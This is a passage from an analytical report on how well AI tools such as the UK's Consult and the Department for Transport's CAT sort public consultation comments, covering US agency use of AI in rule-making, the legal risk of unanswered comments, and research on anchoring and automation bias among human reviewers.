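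F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool makes. If Consult had assigned A and C and the reviewer only A, recall and precision would swap values and the score would still be 2/3. F1 also gives every theme the same weight, so missing a complaint about the connector's colour lowers the score as much as missing a warning that it sparks. This is one reason average agreement is a poor test for a consensus process.

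### The Scottish trial

i.AI first evaluated Consult on a live consultation with the Scottish Government, which was considering how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. About 2,000 people responded. Six officials divided up the answers to six questions and checked Consult's mapping of all of them.

The officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the mean F1 score was 0.76. They took a median of 23 seconds per check. They were probably reading the text rather than clicking through, because longer responses took longer to check, and those that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds. Only one official checked each response, so the trial couldn't measure how closely two officials would have agreed. Makinson and colleagues instead cite an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against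 each other.

The officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so in their judgement Consult missed about two themes for every one it assigned wrongly.

DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* claimed "nearly identical results to officials", and Makinson and colleagues likewise call the rankings of themes near-identical. In their own example, Question 2, the top two themes swapped places after officials checked the results. Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 responses, and theme B second, with 277. The officials removed A from 84 responses and added B to 70, among other changes, which left B first with 329 and A second with 250. The same three themes were still in the top three, as the evaluators point out, but an official who relied on the unchecked results would have misidentified the most common theme.

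Question 2 was also one of Consult's better results, since no theme moved more than one place. In four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places. Most themes moved less than that. A report that called both A and B "common" would have been right under either ranking.

### Comments that fit no theme

Consult and the officials could also label a response "Other" if it gave a reason missing from the list, or "No Reason Given" if it gave no clear reason. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Consult used "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, while the officials used it 723 times.

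In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded that these people gave no reason, but an official thought they had given one that wasn't on the list. If a committee sorted comments on the connector under cost, size and compatibility, an error like this would put a warning about sparks among the comments that need no answer.

Some of the 793 "Other" labels did not result from errors by Consult. Officials said they also used "Other" for generally negative responses, and sometimes because they had overlooked a theme on the list. The evaluation doesn't break down the total by cause, but Makinson and colleagues accept that Consult is bad at noticing missing themes during mapping. The list therefore has to be right before mapping starts.

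Getting the list of themes right was the hardest part for the officials. The four who worked on the sign-off read Consult's proposed themes, a longer list from before its final merging step, and example responses. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer updated the list, and they repeated this several times. They were pleasantly surprised by the first version and happy with the last, but the work took longer than they expected, and each round was as hard as the one before. Part of the strain came from a fear that the list had to be perfect because they couldn't edit it after sign-off. They also found three example responses too few to judge a theme, so i.AI raised the number to ten.

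When the officials returned to the responses marked "Other", they often felt that themes on the long list had covered them. They wished they had trusted Consult's themes more, and they advised other departments to avoid changing too many. This advice seems sensible for officials who spend hours adjusting the wording, but it is less convincing as a general argument for trust, because the long list was produced before Consult's final merging step. Some of the missing themes may have disappeared at that step, in which case officials who accepted the short list unchanged would have lost them too. It would be better to compare the two lists and look for themes that have dropped out. i.AI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since in its next large evaluation the policy team chose its themes from the long list.

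### The Water Commission and agreement between reviewers

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. If that is the total working time, it allows 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, the experts could have checked about 3,400. They must therefore have checked a sample, which is how the Independent Water Commission (2025) describes the evaluation.

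According to the Commission, it used Consult for only part of the analysis. Four campaigns generated 96% of the 50,114 submissions. Two of those campaigns didn't follow the Commission's questionnaire, so it considered their submissions separately. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. Comments to a standards committee mostly resemble these long submissions, because they tend to come from organisations with technical arguments to make.

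In the evaluation, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives figures that are easier to compare. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is still higher than the 55% agreement between the groups, but by much less.

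Even the smaller advantage may come from the design, since reviewers were editing Consult's suggestions. Suppose Consult assigns theme A to a response, then one reviewer adds B and another adds C. Consult scores 2/3 against each reviewer, while the reviewers score only 1/2 against each other, even though both thought Consult had missed something.

This tends to happen whenever two people separately edit the same starting point. A tool could also produce such a result if its answers really were a good compromise between two independent opinions. To find out which explanation is right, the reviewers would have to work without seeing the tool's answers.

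### The Department for Work and Pensions evaluation

The largest test had the same weakness. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming disability benefits and employment support. For the evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. At first, two reviewers separately checked 1,000 answers to each question, and they scored 0.710 against each other. Single reviewers then checked up to 5,000 answers per question, or 70,738 in all. Consult scored 0.816 against the single reviewers, who left its themes unchanged for 73% of answers. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

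However, the two scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the first phase and the second. If that feedback made the themes clearer, a second pair of reviewers would probably have agreed more often too.

An annex on answers collected through a campaign website shows how much scores can differ between phases. In the double-review phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluators took these results as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass human agreement. But in the double-review phase, which allows a direct comparison, Consult scored slightly lower, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The near doubling of its score suggests that the themes or the reviewers changed between phases, so it is risky to compare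 0.816 with 0.710. The low scores also show that reviewers don't always defer to ticks already on the screen.

Reviewers again added more themes (19,047) than they removed (6,498). The evaluators suggest that people were more inclined than Consult to include a theme, but an equally fair reading is that Consult left themes out.

In this evaluation, only the reviewers could mark an answer "None of the above", and they did so for about 3,200 answers (4.5%) in the single-review phase. The evaluators reasonably took the low figure as evidence that the list had no large gaps. But if reviewers stop checking every answer, nobody will be able to apply this label to the unchecked ones. The comparison of rankings has a similar limitation, because it excludes themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question.

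Two of the additional checks are worth copying. Because the consultation was about disability benefits, i.AI tested whether Consult did worse on answers from people who reported a disability or health condition. Reviewers changed the themes Consult had assigned to 27.0% of those answers, and to 27.6% of answers from people who reported none. i.AI had also generated the themes before the consultation closed, and later answers might have raised points the themes didn't cover. After the deadline, a reviewer checked another 200 answers to each question, and Consult scored 0.849. At the evaluation's median of 19 seconds per answer, that check would have taken about 18 hours.

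Consult did less well in an early test that DSIT describes in its official record. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser's labels counted as the correct answers. The two advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the AI. The record doesn't make clear whether anyone could see the AI's answers, but the advisers appear to have labelled the responses from scratch. The AI took three minutes, while the advisers took six hours. The advisers also made procedural errors in 29 of their 1,200 labelled responses, including skipping some.

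### The Department for Transport's blind tests

A reference set made by people who saw the tool's answers can overstate agreement, because any mistake they fail to notice becomes part of the "correct" answer. Suppose a tool gets 75 out of 100 responses right, and reviewers notice 10 of its 25 mistakes. Their corrected set differs from the tool's on 10 responses, so the measured agreement is 90%. If they noticed only five mistakes, it would be 95%. In a blind evaluation, the coders don't see the tool's answers, so carelessness can't raise the tool's score in this way.

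The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used both methods. The department developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, using Google's Gemini models. To generate themes, CAT runs an LLM over the responses several times in different random orders and merges the resulting lists. It also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. The LLM then labels each response several times, and CAT assigns a theme only if it appears in most of the runs.

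| Test | Could people see CAT's answers? | Material | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating themes | No | 11 questions, 165 themes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Generating themes | Yes | 32 questions, 480 main themes | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mapping themes | No | 11 questions, about 9,100 responses | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mapping themes | Yes | 7 questions, 720 responses | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

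In the blind test of theme generation, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. Half of CAT's themes matched none of theirs. People may have missed these themes or thought them unimportant, or CAT may have invented them, and the evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. An LLM decided which themes matched, and it had scored only about 0.8 when compared with human judgements.

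The two tests used different questions, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.93 for mapping doesn't measure the effect of seeing CAT's answers. A blind score can also be too low. If two themes fit a response reasonably well, a coder working alone may choose a different one from CAT, but would rightly have accepted CAT's choice on seeing it. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its live results are open to anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. It also points out that the live reviewers knew the policy area, which many of the blind coders, recruited online, presumably did not.

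Two questions in an annex allow something close to a like-for-like comparison between coding by a reviewer who saw CAT's answers and coding done blind. The department reports Cohen's kappa for both, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels are identical. Kappa between two social researchers was 0.75 on a question about transport in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, and kappa between two researchers was 0.77 on a question about a national transport strategy, so the questions were apparently about equally hard for people. CAT's kappa was 0.92 on the Kharkiv question, where the reviewer had edited its answers, and 0.60 on the strategy question, where the coding was blind. This is the pattern one would expect if seeing the answers raised agreement, but two questions are too few to settle the matter, and they also differed in other ways.

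CAT did better when compared with the coders recruited online, agreeing with them on eight blind questions about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better. This supports the department's claim that CAT performs comparably to people, although the trained researchers on the strategy question set a higher standard.

The department also reports raw agreement of over 92%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every theme that both sides left unticked as an agreement. If the list has 20 themes and a response mentions two, a tool that ticks nothing still agrees with a perfect coder on 18 of the 20 themes, or 90%.

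None of the blind mapping scores reflects missing themes, because people supplied the list. In practice, if CAT fails to find a theme and officials don't add it, every response that raises it will go without that label. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CAT, that tested the whole process without human correction. The best LLM scored 0.45. Newer LLMs would probably do better, but mistakes in the first stage would still carry over into the second.

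### Bias and unusual English

LLMs might do worse on responses in poor English or slang, and so misreport some groups' views more than others'. The department tested this on 3,612 answers from about 1,200 people who had given their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. It used a regression to estimate how CAT's F1 score for each answer varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant.

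It found no evidence of systematic bias. Together, the characteristics explained almost none of the variation in scores. CAT scored less than three percentage points higher on answers from people of Asian or mixed ethnicity than on those from white people. It scored about one point lower on answers from people whose main language wasn't English, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is encouraging for standards bodies, where many participants write in a second language, but the test was quite easy. The department recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online research platform, which suggests that their English was reasonably good. Only 129 had a main language other than English, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The test also covered only mapping, so the regression wouldn't detect whether CAT was more likely to leave a group's concerns off the list.

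### How much people should check

The department recommends spending human time on the list of themes and the final report, and treating a check of the mapping as optional. To help officials decide how many responses to read, it built a calculator from simulated consultations. With 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each raised by at least 5% of respondents, officials should start with a random sample of 120, which gives them about a 95% chance of seeing every theme at least once. They should read more if they keep finding new themes. Users reported that the review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, so 120 would take a little over three hours.

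The method works for common themes but can miss rare ones. A point raised by 25 people out of 5,000 has only about a 45% chance of appearing in the sample. CAT's search for golden insights is meant to find such points, but the sample is too small to show how many it misses. On six questions about booking driving tests, which drew an average of 25,600 responses each, CAT's recall for golden insights was 1.00, meaning that reviewers found none to add. But unless they read a large share of the responses, they would probably not have found a rare point that CAT had missed.

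The department hoped to use the probabilities that an LLM attaches to its own output to identify doubtful labels for people to check. But the LLM assigned a probability close to 100% to every label the department tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. The department may instead look for responses that the separate LLM runs label differently. That seems more promising, though it wouldn't catch mistakes that all the runs share.

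CAT gives officials a confidence interval for each theme's share of the responses by repeatedly drawing random sets from the data. The interval shows how much the share might vary with a different group of respondents. It doesn't account for mislabelling, because if CAT applies a theme too freely, the random sets will overstate that theme too. The department's advice to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt" is probably a better safeguard.

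Users mostly found the themes easy to review and liked being able to trace a theme back to the earlier lists. Some found mistakes that a quick check could miss, such as CAT misreading whether a response was positive or negative. One user asked for a description of the AI's known weaknesses so they could watch for them.

The Scottish officials also wanted to stop checking every response, but they weren't ready to trust the results without human checks. The public may feel the same way. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 144 people discussed Consult in small groups, and the Incubator for AI reports that they strongly supported it and welcomed its built-in human oversight. Their support might weaken if people checked only a small sample of responses.

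Standards committees may not need to make this compromise. At the Scottish pace, one person could check the labels on 300 comments in just under two hours. Technical comments would take longer, but a full check would still be feasible. DSIT found the main themes faster when it used Consult's underlying software on a call for evidence with 800 responses, but officials still had to read every response to write the report.

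The Department for Transport used CAT on a call for evidence about reducing emissions from ports, which is the closest match to a standards committee's workload. Each question drew an average of only 34 responses, but these averaged 260 words, far longer than in the other pilots. The team read all the responses, checked all of CAT's labels and reported that it was pleased with the accuracy, but it didn't calculate a score for the mapping.

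## AI in United States rule-making

A federal agency in the United States must answer every significant comment, even if only one person made the point, so counting the common themes is not enough. An ISO committee goes further and responds to all comments. Several agencies now use AI to sort public comments. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to have an LLM write most of the text of its rules.

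### From proposed rule to final rule

Suppose an agency wants to set a binding safety rule for the connector on home battery chargers. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), it normally first publishes a notice setting out the proposal. Anyone may then submit "data, views, or arguments", which the agency collects in a public online docket. After considering the relevant material, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews major rules during this process.

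The law requires only a "concise general statement", but final rules often run to hundreds of pages, according to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. They are this long partly because agencies expect to be sued. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges often examine the agency's reasoning in detail for errors of fact or logic.

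Courts also require an agency to show that it considered and answered any comment raising a significant issue, a duty the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many of these cases, said that a comment is significant if its claims, assuming they are true, are relevant to the decision and cast doubt on the reasonableness of the agency's position. A comment that says only "I oppose this rule" would not qualify, but a test report showing that the required connector sparks when someone pulls it out under load would.

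### One comment against thousands

This is close to Pete Resnick's account of rough consensus, in which one unanswered technical objection outweighs a hundred messages of support. In *Carlson v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (2019), the same appeals court overturned the Commission's approval of a five-cent stamp price increase because the Commission had not answered objections from Douglas Carlson, a postal customer. The same principle applied, although the case concerned a price rather than an ordinary rule.

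Unlike a standards committee, an agency can issue a rule without anyone's agreement. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed to remove job protections from some career civil servants. OPM counted over 40,500 comments, and about 94% of them opposed the plan, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). OPM issued the final rule in February 2026. It needed legal authority and adequate reasons to do so, but a standards committee facing such opposition could hardly have declared consensus.

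A large number of comments can still have political effects. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a proposal by Southern California's air pollution authority to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority rejected the proposal after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have caused the rejection, but they made opposition look widespread.

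Commenters also have less chance than committee members to correct a bad summary. An ISO committee sees its secretariat's proposed replies before acting on them. In rule-making, a commenter usually learns how the agency understood an objection only when the agency publishes the final rule.

### Grouping copies without losing the odd one out

Most rules attract few comments, but some attract millions. The Center for Progressive Reform cites over 4 million comments on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 2014 Clean Power Plan and over 20 million on the 2017 net neutrality rule. Scottish officials took 23 seconds per response to check Consult's labels. At that rate, one person could check 40,500 comments in about 260 hours, but 20 million would take roughly 128,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work.

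Many of those comments are copies. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that the government provide a common tool for grouping identical or substantively identical comments. An agency could then post one representative copy from each group, but should still count every copy in its published total. ACUS deliberately left open how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of comments on each side.

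An objection can get lost when software classes comments as "substantively identical." Suppose 10,000 people send the same 400-word letter about the charger rule, and one of them adds 30 words describing a test in which the connector sparked. The standard letter makes up about 93% of that person's comment, so software that groups comments sharing at least 90% of their text will file it as a copy, and nobody will read the test result.

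To get around this problem, ACUS suggested software that helps agencies find the unique content of each comment, and said agencies might post only the parts that differ. Removing the standard letter from all 10,000 comments would leave the 30 words about the test and whatever else people had added. Ordinary text comparison can do this without an LLM.

Comments that make similar points in different words are harder to handle. *Comment Analysis*, from the federal government's Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council, describes a pilot of tools that identify themes and group comments with similar meanings. These tools could save a great deal of reading. But "the connector sparks under load" and "the connector overheats under load" are similar in meaning and may need different answers. A reviewer who opens only one comment from the group could miss the other hazard.

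ACUS also considered computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software. It thought they were likely to be less informative, or at least informative in a different way. It also noted a possible legal question, since the APA gives the right to comment to "interested persons". ACUS recommended that agencies flag these comments or store them separately where feasible, and record having done so. If an agency relies on a comment it knows is computer-generated, ACUS recommended disclosing this in the final rule. ESTA, by contrast, dismisses comments in which it finds signs of AI.

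That advice dates from June 2021, before ChatGPT. If a person discovers the sparking connector and has an LLM describe it, the person has supplied the substance, so the definition probably doesn't cover the comment. An agency can't reliably tell from the text who supplied the substance. It is safer to answer the point about sparks whoever wrote it, because a court could treat that point as significant.

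ACUS said only that the agency's own software should be "reliable and appropriate", and set no test of reliability. It may go further soon. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). It has since asked the public for views on the subject, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*.

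### What agencies disclose about their tools

Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. DOT uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. EPA has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on certain rules. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, noted that this could save time as the agency hurried to repeal major climate rules.

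Labels such as "support" and "oppose" are of limited use for finding comments that need an answer. An engineer might write, "I strongly support this rule, but the test in section 4 will not detect sparking." A tool could correctly label this comment "support", and an official looking for objections would then skip it. Even a tool that scored 100% in an accuracy test could therefore lead officials to miss a significant comment.

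One participant in a workshop described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* proposed using AI to categorise, filter and summarise comments while people evaluate their substance. This division is sensible for categorising, but filtering is more dangerous because it determines which comments people see.

Federal agencies disclose little about their use of AI in rule-making. A 2022 law requires them to publish inventories of their AI uses, and EPA's online guide for commenters has a section on the agency's own use of AI. But error rates like those the UK government published for Consult are hard to find for American tools. Rodriguez (2025), in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, reported that lawyers had trouble finding out how, when and why environmental agencies were using AI.

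An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. According to the National Law Review, EPA's 2025 inventory doesn't put its public-comment tools in that class. An official can't take account of a comment that the summary left out, so the tool may affect the decision most when it makes a mistake, although EPA could fairly say that a summary is not itself a decision.

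An inventory entry reveals little about how an agency used a tool on a particular rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher recommends asking the agency directly in a comment on the rule. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did this with OPM's job-protection proposal. It asked OPM to disclose whether it had used AI and, if so, the product, the prompts, the outputs, how staff used them and what quality control they performed. Ascher argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to legal and policy arguments for disclosure, even if it doesn't have to hand over everything.

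Student Defense has sued the Department of Education for records on whether and how it used AI to analyse comments. Its *Complaint* (2025) says the department never responded to a request for these documents. The group sued again in 2026 over further unanswered requests, putting the delay at about three months against a legal limit of 20 business days. In both suits, it is seeking information about the tools and isn't asking a court to overturn a rule. The suits don't establish how much the department used AI, or how well.

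### The Transportation Department's drafting plan

DOT planned to use AI in writing the rules themselves. In December 2025, more than 100 employees attended a demonstration of the department's version of Google Gemini. According to ProPublica, which reconstructed the demonstration from department records and staff interviews, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds.

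The presenter asked the audience for a subject and typed some keywords into Gemini. It returned something that looked like a notice of proposed rule-making, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people would have to obey. Any rule writer would notice the omission, but it weakened a demonstration meant to show how little work would remain.

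In January DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules, only "good enough" ones. He called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider effort, though two administration technology officials doubted this, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

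The promised human review was vague, and ProPublica's account includes no checking procedure or named person who would sign off a draft. The presenter expected staff to deal with false statements in the drafts, so was not very concerned about them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". A 20-minute draft would in principle leave nearly all of the 30 days for checking, but DOT had fewer people to do it. It had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

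Supporters had a reasonable point about speed, since complex rules can take years and people can get hurt in the meantime. The presenter reportedly called much of the explanatory text in DOT's rules "word salad". Some of that text is routine, but agencies also use it to explain their choices and answer comments. The National Academy of Public Administration published a more careful case for AI, proposing tools to help rule writers find overlaps between rules and help the public find the parts that concern them.

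Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law, thought it made sense to try the tools, but with great scepticism. Skerry argues that checking an AI-written record would probably take longer than having experts compile it, because the experts would have to verify each item and look for what was missing.

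Skerry's comparison of LLMs to a phone's predictive text badly underrates the models of 2026, and the time estimate is probably wrong for routine sections. The argument about missing material is stronger, because proofreading a draft won't reveal the comments it fails to answer.

According to one employee, DOT had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January. It is unclear whether the department has since published a rule written mostly by Gemini. Lee reported that by August the department listed categorising comments among its uses of AI. DOT could therefore use one AI tool to draft a rule and another to sort the objections to it. Justin Ubert, a department official, had predicted at a conference that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

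### When a final rule leaves a comment unanswered

Suppose an agency uses an LLM to summarise 5,000 comments on the charger rule. The summary omits an engineer's report that the required connector sparks under load, and the final rule never mentions sparks. The only guide to how a court would respond is older cases in which people overlooked comments, and the outcome with AI could differ.

A manufacturer affected by the rule could sue. It would need to show that the report was submitted in time, that the issue was significant and that the agency didn't answer it. It could show all of this from the docket and the published rule. It wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the omission, or even that the agency used AI. Someone whose objection is missing from ISO minutes has no such record to rely on.

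The agency might reply that it had answered the point in general terms, perhaps by writing that certified connectors are safe. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) suggests that this reply could fail. Commenters had asked whether EPA's plan for reducing air pollution across state lines would still make sense if some states dropped out. EPA pointed to its statement that the plan could continue without them, but the Supreme Court found that this probably didn't answer the question. It put the plan on hold for the states and companies that had sued.

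The agency could also argue that the omission was harmless, since the APA requires judges to consider whether an error was prejudicial. This argument might work if the comment repeated a point the agency had answered elsewhere, but it would be hard to make if the comment raised a new safety hazard. The agency's lawyers could not supply the missing answer in court, because under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) judges assess only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

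The case is harder when the summary distorts a comment and the agency answers the distorted version. The summary might reduce the engineer's report to "one commenter raised concerns about durability", and the final rule might include a good paragraph on durability. The challenger could still win by comparing the report with the reply, but a judge with hundreds of pages to read could easily accept a fluent paragraph that seemed to cover the subject. Tara Aida, whom Skerry quotes, argues that the APA treats written text as a sign that someone has thought about an issue. An LLM can now produce such text even if no one has thought about the issue.

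Using a summary is not unlawful in itself. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed officials to rely on evidence that "competent subordinates" had sifted and analysed. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit warned that staff summaries could distort the record so badly that decision-makers could no longer rely on them. A challenger could argue that an LLM is not a competent subordinate, or that its summary distorted the record that badly. The second argument seems stronger because a judge can check the summary against the comments.

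However, the challenger needs to see the summary to make this argument. Courts normally review the record the agency compiled and won't question officials about how they reached a decision without a strong showing of bad faith. Prompts and internal summaries may never enter that record. Ascher points to cases requiring agencies to explain the assumptions and methods behind their computer models, but accepts that these cases may not cover every use of AI. A tool that estimates how many fires a rule will prevent looks much more like such a model than a tool that sorts comments does. Contractors' software is another obstacle because, as Notice & Comment observes, government purchasing often doesn't include thorough transparency audits.

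Former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that people generally can't trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This would be a serious problem if an agency gave an AI system's conclusion as its reason for a rule. It matters less when the software omits a public comment, because the agency fails to answer the comment whether or not anyone can explain the omission.

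If the manufacturer wins, the court can set the rule aside or return it to the agency for a better explanation while leaving it in force. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the choice depends on how serious the flaw is and how much disruption setting the rule aside would cause. If the comment shows that the required connector is dangerous, leaving the rule in force would require manufacturers to keep fitting that connector. If the comment argues only that the rule should also cover cables, setting the rule aside would remove protection from everybody.

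Either way, the court would not normally order the agency to change the connector. The agency could read the engineer's report, explain why it considers the risk acceptable and issue the same rule again. The new explanation would have to be reasonable, and the manufacturer could challenge it too.

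## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

ISO and IEC tell committees to verify AI output, UK officials check Consult's labels, and the US Transportation Department expected its staff to deal with false statements in AI-drafted rules. All three assume that people can find the mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 40 policies that rest on this assumption and concluded that people are unable to perform the required oversight. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm. None of the standards bodies' policies described so far cites such evidence.

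Reviewers in some experiments caught most of the errors, so Green's conclusion is too broad to apply to AI summaries and labels. The results depend heavily on the kind of error and on what the reviewer saw first. Many of the experiments come from medicine, where AI already drafts clinical notes that a clinician has to sign, so the figures are only a rough guide to standards work.

### When experts accept a wrong answer

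Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate of this bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

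The radiologists had all the evidence they needed on the screen. A chair reviewing minutes usually doesn't have the recording open, so they might do worse. But the simulated product was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, probably far more often than a current LLM misreports a meeting. Rarer errors do less damage in total, but a chair who has seen 50 good summaries may read the next one less carefully.

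Biro and colleagues tested a task closer to reviewing minutes. They gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were submitted unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

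Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false details, and the least experienced left them in. Review should catch this kind of error because it is specific, visible on the page, and contradicted by something the reviewer can look up.

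### Does seeing the AI's label change the reviewer's?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the most direct test of anchoring in theme mapping. The researchers recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes, mostly about vaccines and the pandemic in New York, and participants chose from a list of 20 labels. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. The highlighted answers closely resemble the ticks officials see on Consult's review screen.

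People chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on the presentation. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. All five readers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels in the unaided group, and on 38% when the form highlighted them.

These changes also made GPT-4 look much more accurate, although its answers stayed the same. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people working unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its text suggestions.

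The experiment can't show how much of the change was for the worse, because it had no independently established right answers to separate useful reminders from deference. With 20 labels to remember, some people probably overlooked one and then recognised it as correct when GPT-4 suggested it. Either way, the effect could change a consultation's findings. Unaided readers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, whereas readers who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. An official counting themes would have reported this motive as rare in the first case and fairly common in the second.

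The suggestions also did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference. They reported more confidence in their work when they had help, which is a problem if a committee treats a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a record is accurate.

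By contrast, a much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little sign of anchoring. Two people checked an LLM's emotion labels for 40 text fragments, and their agreement with it was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the LLM's labels, agreement fell only slightly but labelling took about 50% longer, so they reasonably went back to showing the labels. Such a small sample is weak evidence against anchoring in general, but it suggests that the effect depends on the task.

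Schroeder and colleagues show that a score can be much too high when the reviewers have seen the answers, even if several people check every label. But they also warn that experts might resist suggestions better than people recruited online, as the more experienced radiologists did, so their results don't imply that Consult's scores of about 0.8 would fall to 0.47 in a blind test.

### Why omissions are harder to find

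If the minutes of a two-hour meeting say that a laboratory found no sparks in a connector, a reviewer who doubts this can find the laboratory's report in the recording and replay a minute or two. To check whether the minutes left out anything, such as a delegate's warning about sparks, the reviewer has to replay the whole meeting, even after finding one omission, because there may be others.

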